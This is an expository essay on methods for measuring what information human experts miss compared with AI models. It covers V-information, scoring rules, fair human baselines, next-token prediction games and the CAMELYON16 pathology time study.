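V-information is predictive value measured with a logarithmic score, for a user limited to the rules in V. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed amount of random error, it equals the amount of variance those rules explain.

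For example, suppose a scan can show two marks, each present in half of patients, independently of the other. The patient is ill if exactly one mark is present, so neither mark alone predicts illness. A reader who gives each mark a weight and adds them up can do no better than guess, so the scan contains zero bits of usable information for her. A reader who checks whether the marks differ gets one bit from the same scan, which is enough to determine the outcome.

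Xu and colleagues use encryption to make the same point. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the original text, but a person can predict almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information without adding Shannon information. Similarly, an image filter that turns a faint change in texture into a visible patch adds no information to the scan, but it could let a radiologist use what was already there.

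The same image can therefore contain more usable information for a model than for a person, or more for the person if it includes a cue that only people know how to interpret. Investigators can estimate V-information for a type of neural network by training one and testing it, but nobody can list the rules in an expert's V. The predictive value of her current judgements gives only a minimum for her V-information, because she may be capable of a better rule than the one she uses. More time or training would enlarge her set of rules. Since every set includes the rule of stating the base rate, enlarging it cannot reduce the information she can use.

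*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, the information that is usable beyond what another variable provides, which corresponds to added value. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the observer would have predicted better without the input. Among the 1,000 cases, the expert said no to 90 that were positive. Her answer lowers the best forecast that they are positive from 20% to 12%, so its value in each is log₂(0.12/0.20), or about −0.74 bits. A list of such cases would be a good place to start looking for what she misses.

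Epiplexity, a newer measure, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). It doesn't depend on any particular outcome, so it can't show whether an expert missed something relevant to the diagnosis.

### Dependence on the scoring rule

All these values depend on how the investigator scores a decision. The next table gives the values for the same 1,000 cases under four scoring rules. In the last row, a missed positive case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, so the best decision is to flag any case with a risk above 10%.

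| Scoring rule | Expert | Model | Both | Model adds | Expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic score, in bits | 0.078 | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.109 | 0.025 |
| Share of correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A miss costs nine false alarms | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The expert's judgement carries a similar share of the available value under the Brier score (44%) and the logarithmic score (42%). When only the share of correct answers counts, her judgement has no value by itself. Even when she predicts yes, the chance of a positive case is only 44%, so an ideal user would still answer no. The model's prediction doesn't help by itself either, because a yes raises the chance to exactly 50%. But when both predictions are yes, the chance is 60%, and answering yes to those 150 cases raises the number of correct answers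 from 800 to 830.

Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's added value can be any multiple of its standalone value, from zero upwards. In one of their examples, doctors treat a rare disease only when they are very sure of the diagnosis. The doctor's evidence and the AI's may each be too weak to justify treatment alone but strong enough when combined. Equally accurate models can also differ in added value, as Guo and colleagues arranged in a house-price experiment.

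If the investigator knows what decision the prediction is for, she should weight errors by their consequences in that decision. Often she doesn't know, or the consequences vary from patient to patient. She can then use an ordering of signals that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. It ranks one signal as more informative than another if an ideal user would do at least as well with it in every possible decision.

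For a yes-or-no outcome, testing every threshold can replace testing every decision, which would be impossible. Each threshold is a level of risk at which the user switches from one action to the other, such as the 10% in the table. Guo and colleagues use a proof that a signal's value in any decision is a weighted sum of its values at these thresholds. They compared their five X-ray models at thresholds one percentage point apart. VisionTransformer added the most to the radiologists' labels at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least.

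In the 1,000 cases, the model is more informative than the expert in the sense that randomly changing about 28% of its yeses to no and 5% of its noes to yes would produce a signal exactly as good as the expert's. A scrambled copy of a signal can't be better than the original for any purpose. The expert's actual answers still add 0.0049 because they are not a scrambled copy of the model's.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. If one test is better for ruling a disease out and another for confirming it, their relative value depends on the decision threshold. The ordering also doesn't measure how much more informative one signal is than another, so an investigator who wants to know how much the expert missed has to choose a scoring rule and report it.

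### Estimation error

A thousand cases is a small sample for this purpose. In the worked example, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 0.016 to 0.033 for the model's added value and about 0.001 to 0.009 for the expert's. A study of that size could establish that the expert missed predictive information the model used, but it could barely establish the reverse, because the expert's range almost reaches zero.

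The fitting method also affects the estimate. Guo and colleagues estimated the predictive value of the X-ray features as 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) and 0.076 with a neural network. The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest. The neural network had the best Brier score of the three but the lowest predictive value, which shouldn't happen if all three share the same baseline, so something besides the method may also have varied.

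They prove that the error from poor calibration is at most twice the expected calibration error, for scores between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error is the average difference between each predicted probability and how often the outcome occurs when the model predicts it. Gradient boosting had the lowest, at 0.026, so its estimate of 0.108 could be off by up to 0.052. For the other two methods, the limit is almost as large as the estimate. The limit also doesn't cover information that the fitting method failed to find.

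Images and text are harder still, because if every scan is unique, a flexible rule can memorise the outcomes and make the available value look as high as a perfect score. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar inputs into clusters and treat each cluster as one value of the signal. They choose the grouping that scores best on new cases, excluding any that scores much better on the cases used to fit it.

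With proper testing on new cases, the remaining errors mostly make the model's added value look too small. No fitted rule can beat the ideal user on average, but a rule that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement alone will usually score close to the best possible. The rule that combines the judgement with the signal is harder to fit well, so its score tends to fall further short.

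## Measuring what the unaided expert can do

Since added value depends on the expert's recorded answers, the test has to draw out as much of what she knows as possible.

Psychologists who study babies have the same problem. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they didn't know this, perhaps only because they can't control their hands well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to separate competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when tested.

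A radiologist's failure on a test is more informative if the test gave her every chance to succeed. Attempts to teach chimpanzees language show why. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. His failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing had removed the obvious obstacle.

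Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** For example, researchers can pass images through a model of the human retina before a network receives them.
- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** An image classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so it may call a striped pattern a crossword puzzle. When experimenters made people pick from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
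- **Adapt the task to each side.** People's ability to recognise an object drops abruptly once a picture is cropped too far, while a network's had seemed to fade gradually. But the crops had been chosen to suit people. With crops chosen for the network, its accuracy dropped abruptly too.

An investigator testing what an expert can get from a scan can adapt the question and how the expert answers it, but not the scan itself, because the expert and the model would then have different inputs.

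### Understanding speech that nobody can transcribe

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues put voice commands through a program that removed the sounds a particular speech recogniser didn't use. The recogniser still accepted the commands, but none of the people who heard them could transcribe them, so the researchers concluded that the commands were unintelligible to humans.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips by the same method and asked easier questions. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments and analysed the answers of those who passed checks on their attention and sound quality, on average 77% of participants. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in every experiment.

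| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Hear a clip played forwards and backwards, and pick the one that contains English | 70.6% |
| Hear one clip, and decide whether it contains English | 62.2% |
| Hear a familiar phrase without its last word, and pick that word from two options | 67.6% |
| The same, but with the options hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Hear a sum such as "six minus two", and pick the answer from two options | 64.6% |

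In the third task, seeing the options might have helped people make out the phrase when they replayed the clip. The fourth task tested this by playing the clip only once, before people saw any options, and they were still right 69.8% of the time.

A listener who catches only the word "crying" could complete "It is no use crying over spilled", but solving a sum requires hearing almost every word. Someone who heard only "minus" might still improve her chances by picking the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the sums for which this strategy gives the wrong answer. People got 67.8% of those right.

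Someone who understood 29% of the sums and guessed the rest would get 64.6% right, so these figures don't mean that people understood two-thirds of the clips. The listeners also knew they would hear a sum, which narrowed the possibilities to 110. Still, their understanding was clearly well above the zero that the transcription test had measured.

### Choosing how the expert answers

People did 8 percentage points better when they compared two clips than when they judged one, though the clips were the same. Most of that difference probably comes from the test format, since a listener who hears only one clip has less evidence for each answer. Suppose that ratings of how speech-like the clips sound form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for forwards clips and one for backwards clips. A listener who is right 70.6% of the time with two clips would then be right only about 65% of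 the time with one, even if she used the best possible threshold for telling them apart. So percentages from the two kinds of test shouldn't be compared directly.

In a forced-choice test, an expert sees one random positive case and one random negative case and has to pick the positive one. The share of pairs she gets right is her AUC. This is a good test of how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart, because her reluctance to flag cases doesn't affect the score. It is a poor guide to how many patients she would send for a biopsy, since no radiologist at work knows that exactly one of two patients is ill.

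A yes-or-no form hides finer judgements of risk, and the loss can be substantial. Suppose an expert privately sorts 1,000 patients into three groups:

- 600 with a 5% risk
- 250 with a 30% risk
- 150 with a 63% risk

If she reports these groups, her judgement has a predictive value of 0.044 by the Brier score. If she can only say yes or no, the value falls to 0.033 when she says yes to only the last group, and to 0.034 when she says yes to the last two. Either way, a yes-or-no answer loses about a quarter of her information.

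A rating scale avoids most of this loss, and the investigator can work out afterwards how often each rating proved correct. Probabilities allow finer distinctions, but people need to learn how to use them. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object to imposing such scales on tasks where doctors normally answer yes or no, citing a study that used a 100-point scale for lung nodules, which radiologists only ever report as present or absent. Their objection is a good one when the results are used to measure ordinary clinical performance, but a scale is still better for finding out what a radiologist can extract from a scan, provided she has practised with it. She can also give a yes or no for each case to show how she would have acted.

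### Averaging several readers

Studies in which readers give yes-or-no answers often average the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, then plot the result as one "average doctor" beside the model's ROC curve. (An ROC curve shows the model's sensitivity at every false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the AUC.) This averaging makes doctors look worse than they are.

Two hypothetical radiologists separate sick from healthy patients equally well but have different thresholds for calling a patient sick. A model with exactly their skill has an AUC of 0.92.

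| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 60% | 96% |
| Radiologist who flags readily | 96% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 78% | 78% |
| Model at the same specificity as the average | 89% | 78% |

Both radiologists' results are on the model's curve, but their average is 11 points below it because the curve bulges upwards and the midpoint of a straight line between two points on it lies underneath. The average describes the results of a hospital that assigns each patient to one of the two radiologists at random, but it doesn't describe the skill of either one. Comparing the model with this average makes it appear to beat the radiologists even though it is no better than they are.

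Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a summary ROC curve to the readers' results instead of averaging them. This is a standard method for combining studies of medical tests. They applied it to a comparison between a model and 22 dermatologists, who decided which skin lesions needed a biopsy. The average dermatologist had fallen inside the model's curve, which suggested that the model was better. But judging by the shape of the model's curve, only 4 of the 22 were worse than that average. The summary curve gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), against the model's 0.94.

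The reversal shows that the model's apparent advantage could come entirely from the averaging, but it doesn't prove that the dermatologists were better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the 22 results off a published graph by eye, and a summary AUC depends on the assumed shape of the curve at thresholds none of the readers used. They cite a systematic review that found the same kind of averaging in at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI.

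The uncertainty in an estimate of expert performance depends on the number of readers as well as the number of cases. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the model's AUC was 0.77 and the summary AUC for four radiologists was 0.73. The original researchers used a different measure and reported that their model was significantly better. But the confidence interval for the radiologists' AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.83, partly because there were only four of them. Confidence intervals based only on the number of cases leave out this source of uncertainty.

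An average also depends on who counts as skilled. One skin cancer study had 301 readers, of whom 48 had less than a year's experience and only 15 had more than ten years. Their pooled average would describe only that particular mix of readers. A separate curve for each level of experience is more useful, because existing training can probably close a gap that only beginners show.

### Guessing the next letter

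Predicting the next piece of a text allows an unusually clean comparison between people and models. Both can have the same inputs, the text supplies the outcome, and nobody's decision affects that outcome. People also have a lifetime of experience with language, though hardly any with this kind of test.

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) tested how predictable English is by showing a person the beginning of a passage and having her guess the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until she was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times. The main experiment used 100 extracts from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

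He turned the guesses into an estimate of English's entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty of a perfect predictor. One bit is the penalty for giving the correct letter a probability of one half. If qᵢ is the share of letters found on the i-th guess, the entropy lies between

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i  and  −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The formula gives a range because a count of guesses doesn't show how sure the person was. Suppose she finds 80% of letters on her first guess and the rest on her second. She may have been 80% sure of her first guess every time, for an average penalty of 0.72 bits. Or she may have been certain of 60% of the letters and split evenly between two options for the others, for an average penalty of 0.40 bits. These are the formula's upper and lower limits. For English with about 100 letters of context, Shannon's limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

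In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) measured the missing confidence by having people bet on the next character. A player divides her capital among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1, so staking a fraction b on the correct one multiplies her capital by 27b. If she turns $1 into S dollars over n characters, her average penalty is log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n bits per character. A player who always puts half her capital on the correct character has a penalty of one bit per character.

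In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), twelve people played with text from the same biography, and their penalties ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. The best score is equivalent to giving the correct letter a probability of 41% every time, and the worst is equivalent to 27%. A study that recruited only the best player would have reached a very different view of human ability from one that recruited only the worst.

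Betting gives more information than guessing but takes more effort from participants. When Ren and colleagues tried it with paid online workers, most quit before the end. The researchers went back to the guessing game, collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people, and estimated the entropy at 1.22 bits per letter after extrapolating to unlimited context.

### People against language models

People were once much better than machines at predicting text, and in a note written in the 1990s Kontoyiannis asked what made them so much more efficient. By 2022, machines were better. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two games that used text from web pages, run for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

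In the first game, 60 people guessed the next token (the unit in which language models process text, often a word or part of one). After each guess, they saw the correct token and moved on to the next. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model even then, beat every player.

Counting correct guesses ignores confidence, so the second game asked for probabilities. Nobody can assign a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by a small model, GPT-2 small. They rated how likely each was to be the original, using 11 options between 1% and 99%. From 1,640 answers, the researchers estimated the penalty people would have received if they had given a probability for every token. It was larger than GPT-2 small's.

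The second result is weaker evidence about what people know. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what comes next. It also relies on a scoring rule that encourages honest answers only from people who understand it, and some players found the rule confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the poor score probably reflects difficulty with probabilities as well as with language. They also tested the method on models whose true penalties they knew, and it underestimated those penalties by up to half a bit. The same error would have made people look better than they were.

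Both games asked people to predict text. A widely cited earlier claim put people's perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty in bits, so lower is better.) According to Shlegeris and colleagues, the figure of 12 came from people rating how human various sentences sounded, not from people predicting text. Other researchers had fitted a curve relating such ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extended it far beyond those models.

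### How much of the gap is lack of practice?

Seven people in the first game made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. Their accuracy was between 26% and 32%, around the average for all players. Since they saw the right answer after every guess, unfamiliarity with the game probably explains little of the 27-point gap. But there were only seven volunteers, and the figures appear to be averages over all of each player's guesses, which would partly hide any late improvement. They also had far less practice than a language model, which makes billions of predictions in training.

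Having to predict tokens was a bigger handicap, because fluent readers have never had to guess where a model's vocabulary splits an unusual word. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from removing word fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

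General knowledge is another likely cause of the gap. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that language models can store much more of it than people can, which may confound the comparison. A better memory for facts is a real advantage in prediction, so correcting for it would be wrong if the question is who predicts better, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether people fail to understand the passage in front of them. Researchers could test the effect of general knowledge by letting people use reference works, as Shannon did, but not look up the passage itself.

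Writing well and predicting well are different skills. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but were worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Similarly, a doctor may be good at choosing treatments without ever having practised estimating risks numerically.

These figures are out of date, since language models have improved greatly since 2022. The experiment is still useful as a warning about how to interpret a large gap. The format of the task explains some of the gap and a few hours' practice explains very little, but the study can't separate the effect of greater knowledge from that of much longer training.

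### Recruiting people and reporting the test

Pay can affect the result as much as the form of the questions does. Redwood paid players of the first game $30 an hour, so careless guesses didn't reduce their pay. Of the 54 people in the second game, only 19 finished the first set of 40 questions and only 11 finished the second set of 80. An investigator who wants people's best work should pay a bonus for accuracy, explain the scoring with examples, and give them practice with feedback on cases that don't count. If experts keep improving during practice, the investigator should wait until their scores level off before testing them. The investigator should also report how many people dropped out, because those who stay may be more skilled or more patient.

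AI developers face the same questions when they compare a model with people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, proposed a general framework for such studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline, meaning the human results used for comparison:

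- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- their results, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the conditions of the test, including what resources they could use

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models with the standard and found that the companies' practices differed noticeably from its criteria.

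Reporting a test in full lets readers spot unfairness, but it doesn't make the test fair. Carlini and colleagues could have reported every detail of their transcription test and still concluded that nobody understood the commands. To guard against this, the investigator can run a small pilot study and, if experts fail the main task, give some of them an easier version, such as a forced choice between two cases. Success on the easier version would show that the main test doesn't capture something they know.

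## Defining the expert with unlimited attention

The expert with unlimited attention is a benchmark for the best an expert could do with the same inputs and unlimited time to study and reread them, but without new training, outcome feedback or model output. Investigators need this benchmark because even a good test format can only bring out what an expert noticed, not what she would have noticed with more time. No standard definition seems to exist, so investigators have to choose the boundaries and report them.

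Suppose a radiologist finds a sign of cancer only after reading an article that describes it. Whether an investigator concludes that she had lacked time or training depends on whether the investigator's definition of unlimited attention allows her to read the article.

### What the expert may use

| Aid | Allowed? | Effect of moving the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom and ordinary contrast controls | Yes | Without them, a poor display counts as a failure of attention |
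| Notes and a calculator | Yes | Without them, forgetting counts as a failure to extract information |
| Reference books | Yes, the ones she normally uses | Without them, lapses of memory count against her; with unlimited study, the benchmark starts to include training |
| Colleagues | No | With them, the benchmark describes a team |
| Outcomes of earlier cases | No | With them, she can learn new cues during the test |
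| Further training | No | With it, lack of time and lack of experience become impossible to tell apart |

A reasonable test for whether the expert may use an image tool is whether someone could have made it without knowing which patients had cancer. Contrast controls and general-purpose filters meet this test, and they add no information to a scan. But a filter built to highlight the textures that REDMOD, the pancreas model, found most predictive would give the expert something the model learned from patients' outcomes.

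Reference books are harder to classify, because there is no sharp line between looking up a fact and learning a skill. The dictionary in Shannon's experiment helped his subject use what she already knew about English, but a book that describes a cue the expert has never heard of is closer to a lesson. The investigator can fix the list of books in advance and leave out anything that describes what the model found.

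A colleague may know something the expert doesn't, and combining two opinions also cancels out some of each person's inconsistency, which needs to be measured separately. A hospital that always has two people read a scan may well prefer a benchmark for pairs, but it should then compare the model with pairs from the start.

A study can give experts outcome feedback by accident, for instance by having them practise using a probability scale on cases and then showing them the answers. If those cases come from the same task, the experts may also learn what predicts the outcome. It is safer to teach the scale with unrelated questions. Telling the experts the base rate is fine, because it doesn't help distinguish one case from another.

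### Time, effort and copies

People stop examining an input for reasons other than lack of time. A radiologist may stop because she is tired or bored, or because she thinks another five minutes would be wasted. The simplest interpretation of "unlimited attention", the same expert with no time limit, doesn't remove these other reasons.

The economic theory of rational inattention assumes that people choose how closely to look, and stop when they expect that looking further won't be worth the effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine* (2023), use the theory to study how a machine's predictions change a person's decisions. Their equations also suggest another version of the benchmark, the same expert when attention takes her no effort.

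Suppose that a correct yes-or-no answer is worth 1 to the expert and a wrong one is worth 0. She knows the base rate, μ, and can obtain information about a case at a cost of λ per unit, where one unit is about 1.44 bits. If looking is worthwhile at all, the share of cases she calls positive is

p = μ/(1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ)/(e^(1/λ) − 1),

and her sensitivity is p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p). The table shows the results for a base rate of 20%.

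| Cost of a unit of attention (λ) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 99.6% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, she doesn't look at all, because calling every case negative is right 80% of the time and the gain from looking would be smaller than the cost of her attention. Halving that cost from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles her sensitivity, even though her eyesight and training don't change. Only the cost relative to the reward matters in this model, so doubling the reward for a correct answer would have the same effect. This is another reason to pay experts for accuracy as well as give them more time.

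The last row is too optimistic for real experts and can far exceed the benchmark. In the model, an expert can learn the truth about any case if she pays enough attention, so at zero attention cost she makes no mistakes. A real scan may not contain the answer, or may contain it in a form she can't perceive.

The theory also gives a reason to withhold the model's output from the expert during the test. *Human and Machine* shows that accurate machine input always improves a person's overall accuracy but can make some kinds of error more likely. An expert who has seen the output will look at the case differently, so her score no longer measures what she could have found alone.

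Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more extreme idealisation in his 2016 essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (HCH is a recursive abbreviation of the title). In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she can hand parts of her question to copies of herself, and they can hand parts of those parts to further copies. Christiano wanted a precise account of what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of thought, as a standard that AI systems might be trained to meet.

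A pathologist with this kind of help could give each of 1,000 copies one small area of a slide to examine for an hour. Copies that were unsure about a cell could ask others to look at it too. None of them would have to search the whole slide or work to exhaustion.

HCH removes limits on calculation that no lone expert could overcome. Given the pixel values of a CT scan, enough copies could work out all 40 of REDMOD's texture measures by arithmetic, if one of them thought to try. They still wouldn't know which measures predict cancer, because copying a person doesn't add to her experience of outcomes.

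Dividing up the work can also lose information. A pathologist who sees a whole lymph node may notice that one region looks out of place, while a copy who sees only that region has nothing to compare it with. So HCH could do better or worse than one expert who spends a month on the slide.

Nobody can run HCH or give an expert unlimited attention, so investigators can only give real experts more time and a good reason to use it.

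### Thirty hours with 129 slides

The CAMELYON16 competition provides one of the few direct measurements of how much extra time can help experts. Breast cancer can spread to the lymph nodes under the arm, and pathologists check for this by examining thin slices of the nodes under a microscope. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) compared pathologists with 32 algorithms on slides from 129 patients. Of these slides, 49 contained metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere. In 27 of the 49, the largest metastasis was a micrometastasis, a cluster of tumour cells between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across.

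The outcome didn't depend on how well anyone read the routinely stained slides. If a slide was difficult to read or appeared free of tumour, the researchers applied a second stain to the tissue that makes tumour cells stand out. The pathologists and algorithms being compared saw only the routine stain.

Eleven pathologists examined the glass slides under a microscope. They had about two hours for the whole set but could exceed the limit without penalty. They took between 72 and 180 minutes, and the median was 120 minutes, or about 56 seconds per slide. They rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor".

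Another pathologist worked without a time limit. She studied digital images of the slides at high magnification and marked every metastasis she could find. This took her about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

| | Eleven pathologists, two hours (average) | One pathologist, 30 hours | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all slides | 0.810 | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| AUC, larger metastases | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
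| AUC, micrometastases | 0.685 | 0.943 | 0.997 |
| Sensitivity | 62.8% | 93.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.7% | |

The best algorithm scored 0.184 higher than the eleven pathologists. The unhurried pathologist scored 0.156 higher than the eleven, so on a simple reading, extra time closed 85% of the gap. For micrometastases alone, the figure is 83%. For larger metastases, there was hardly any gap, and the unhurried pathologist slightly outscored the algorithm.

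Almost all the errors were misses. The eleven panel pathologists missed an average of 18 of the 49 positive slides, and about 17 of those contained only micrometastases. The unhurried pathologist missed three, all with only micrometastases. Both the panel and the unhurried pathologist raised a false alarm on about one of the 80 healthy slides, so she didn't find more cancer just by being more willing to call a slide positive.

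The ratings suggest that the eleven missed cancers because they never came across the tumour cells. If they had answered only yes or no, their average AUC would have been the average of their sensitivity and specificity, 0.807. Using five steps raised it to just 0.810, so they showed hardly more doubt about the cancers they missed than about the healthy slides. However, some of them may have had doubts and just avoided the middle of the scale.

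Even after thirty hours, the unhurried pathologist had found only 72.4% of the individual metastases, though she marked no healthy tissue as tumour. She did better on whole slides because finding one metastasis was enough to classify a slide correctly. The best algorithm found about the same share of metastases when its threshold allowed one false detection per 80 healthy slides, and 83% with a looser threshold.

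### Doubts about the 85%

The largest problem is that only one pathologist worked without a time limit. The AUCs of the eleven pathologists with a time limit ranged from 0.738 to 0.884, a spread almost as wide as the improvement credited to time. If she would have scored 0.884 under the same limit, the extra time closed 75% of her gap with the model. The small number of slides adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for her AUC runs from 0.927 to 0.998. That range alone would put the share of the gap closed anywhere from 64% to slightly over 100%.

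She differed from the eleven in more than the time she had. She used a screen instead of a microscope and had over two years' experience with digital slides. She also had to mark every metastasis, which probably made her search each slide systematically, while the eleven only had to rate each slide. Some of them might have done better in two hours with the same instruction.

The eleven pathologists may also have been less thorough than they could have been. Dutch hospitals must apply the second stain to any slide that looks clear, so pathologists there know that a later check will catch many of their misses. Time pressure can't be the only reason for the errors, because the fastest pathologist finished in 72 minutes and chose not to use the additional time available, as rational inattention would predict.

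The algorithm's score is also biased upward, because it was the best of 32 on these slides, and picking a winner after seeing the results favours algorithms that were lucky as well as good. The top five algorithms had an average AUC of 0.960, slightly below the unhurried pathologist's, so extra time closed the whole gap between the pathologist and that average.

Even so, time may well have mattered. Fifteen fewer misses out of 49, with no more false alarms, is a big difference, and no hurried pathologist came close to that result. But the 85% figure is a rough estimate from one person's work.

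We also shouldn't expect similar results in other tasks. In CAMELYON16, experts had checked the tumour outlines on the images, so pathologists could recognise a tumour once they had found it. The difficulty was finding a fraction of a millimetre of tumour in a large piece of tissue, and more time helps with that. The pancreas scans contained no visible mass, so another ten hours might not help someone who doesn't know what change in texture to look for.

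A later experiment also suggests that searching was the main difficulty. Steiner and colleagues (2018) had six pathologists read 70 slides of the same kind with and without an algorithm's help, at least four weeks apart (Caldonazzi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023, *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*). With the algorithm's help, sensitivity rose from 83% to 91%, and the time spent on a micrometastasis fell from 116 seconds to 61, according to a review by Ivanov, Khalid and colleagues (2025), *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*. The time a pathologist needs evidently depends on how much tissue she has to search.

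Across the two studies, unaided pathologists' sensitivity to micrometastases was 38% at 56 seconds per slide, 83% at 116 seconds and 89% at 14 minutes. The three figures come from different people, and the middle one also comes from different slides, so better readers or easier slides could explain the rise even if extra time had no effect.

### Measuring a score-against-time curve

A better study would test the same readers at several time budgets:

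1. Choose budgets that double, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes per case. The longest should go well beyond normal practice.
2. Assign cases to budgets at random, so that different readers see each case at different budgets. No reader should see a case twice, because she might remember it.
3. Tell readers the budget before each case, and keep the case on the screen until the time runs out. Otherwise some will stop early.
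4. Keep the equipment, the instructions and the form of the answer the same at every budget. Spread the work over several days, since an exhausted reader may have plenty of time and very little attention.
5. Fit a curve to the scores, both for each reader and for the group, and compare it with the model's score on the same cases.

A simple curve for scores that rise and then level off is

S(t) = S_max − (S_max − S₀)·e^(−t/τ).

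Here t is the time per case, S₀ is the score at a glance and S_max is the plateau. The constant τ shows how quickly the reader approaches the plateau. After a time τ, her score has improved by 63% of the difference between S₀ and S_max. The estimate of S_max is the estimated score of the expert with unlimited attention.

The longest time budgets matter most. The table compares a reader whose AUC levels off at 0.95 (S₀ = 0.70, τ = 3 minutes) with one whose AUC rises by a fixed amount each time her budget doubles.

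| Minutes per case | Levels off | Same gain for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| 16 | 0.949 | 0.995 |

An investigator who stopped the study at four minutes couldn't tell these readers apart. If the model's AUC were 0.99, one reader would never match it and the other would match it in 16 minutes. The investigator's choice of which formula to fit would determine which conclusion the study reached.

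The investigator can test for a plateau by comparing readers' performance at the two longest budgets. She should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, and accept a plateau only if the confidence interval rules out a larger gain. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will usually find none even if readers are still improving.

That takes a lot of cases. If sensitivity is about 90% at both budgets and readers judge 200 positive cases at each, the 95% interval for the difference extends about six percentage points either way. Even if the two results are identical, the interval includes a gain of five points. Ruling out a gain of two points would take about 1,700 readings of positive cases at each budget, and more if several readers judge the same cases, because they will tend to miss the same ones.

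Some curves will be flat from the start. Lepori and Firestone found no evidence in their speech experiments that replaying a clip helped listeners. But the experiments didn't isolate the effect of extra time, because the listeners who could replay the clip also saw the possible answers earlier.

A reader's performance can also fall with more time, because she may start to find suspicious shapes in healthy tissue or talk herself out of a correct first impression. The unhurried pathologist in CAMELYON16 shows that this needn't happen, since her specificity was no lower than the panel's. But a fitted curve that can only rise would hide any decline, so investigators should plot the raw scores as well.

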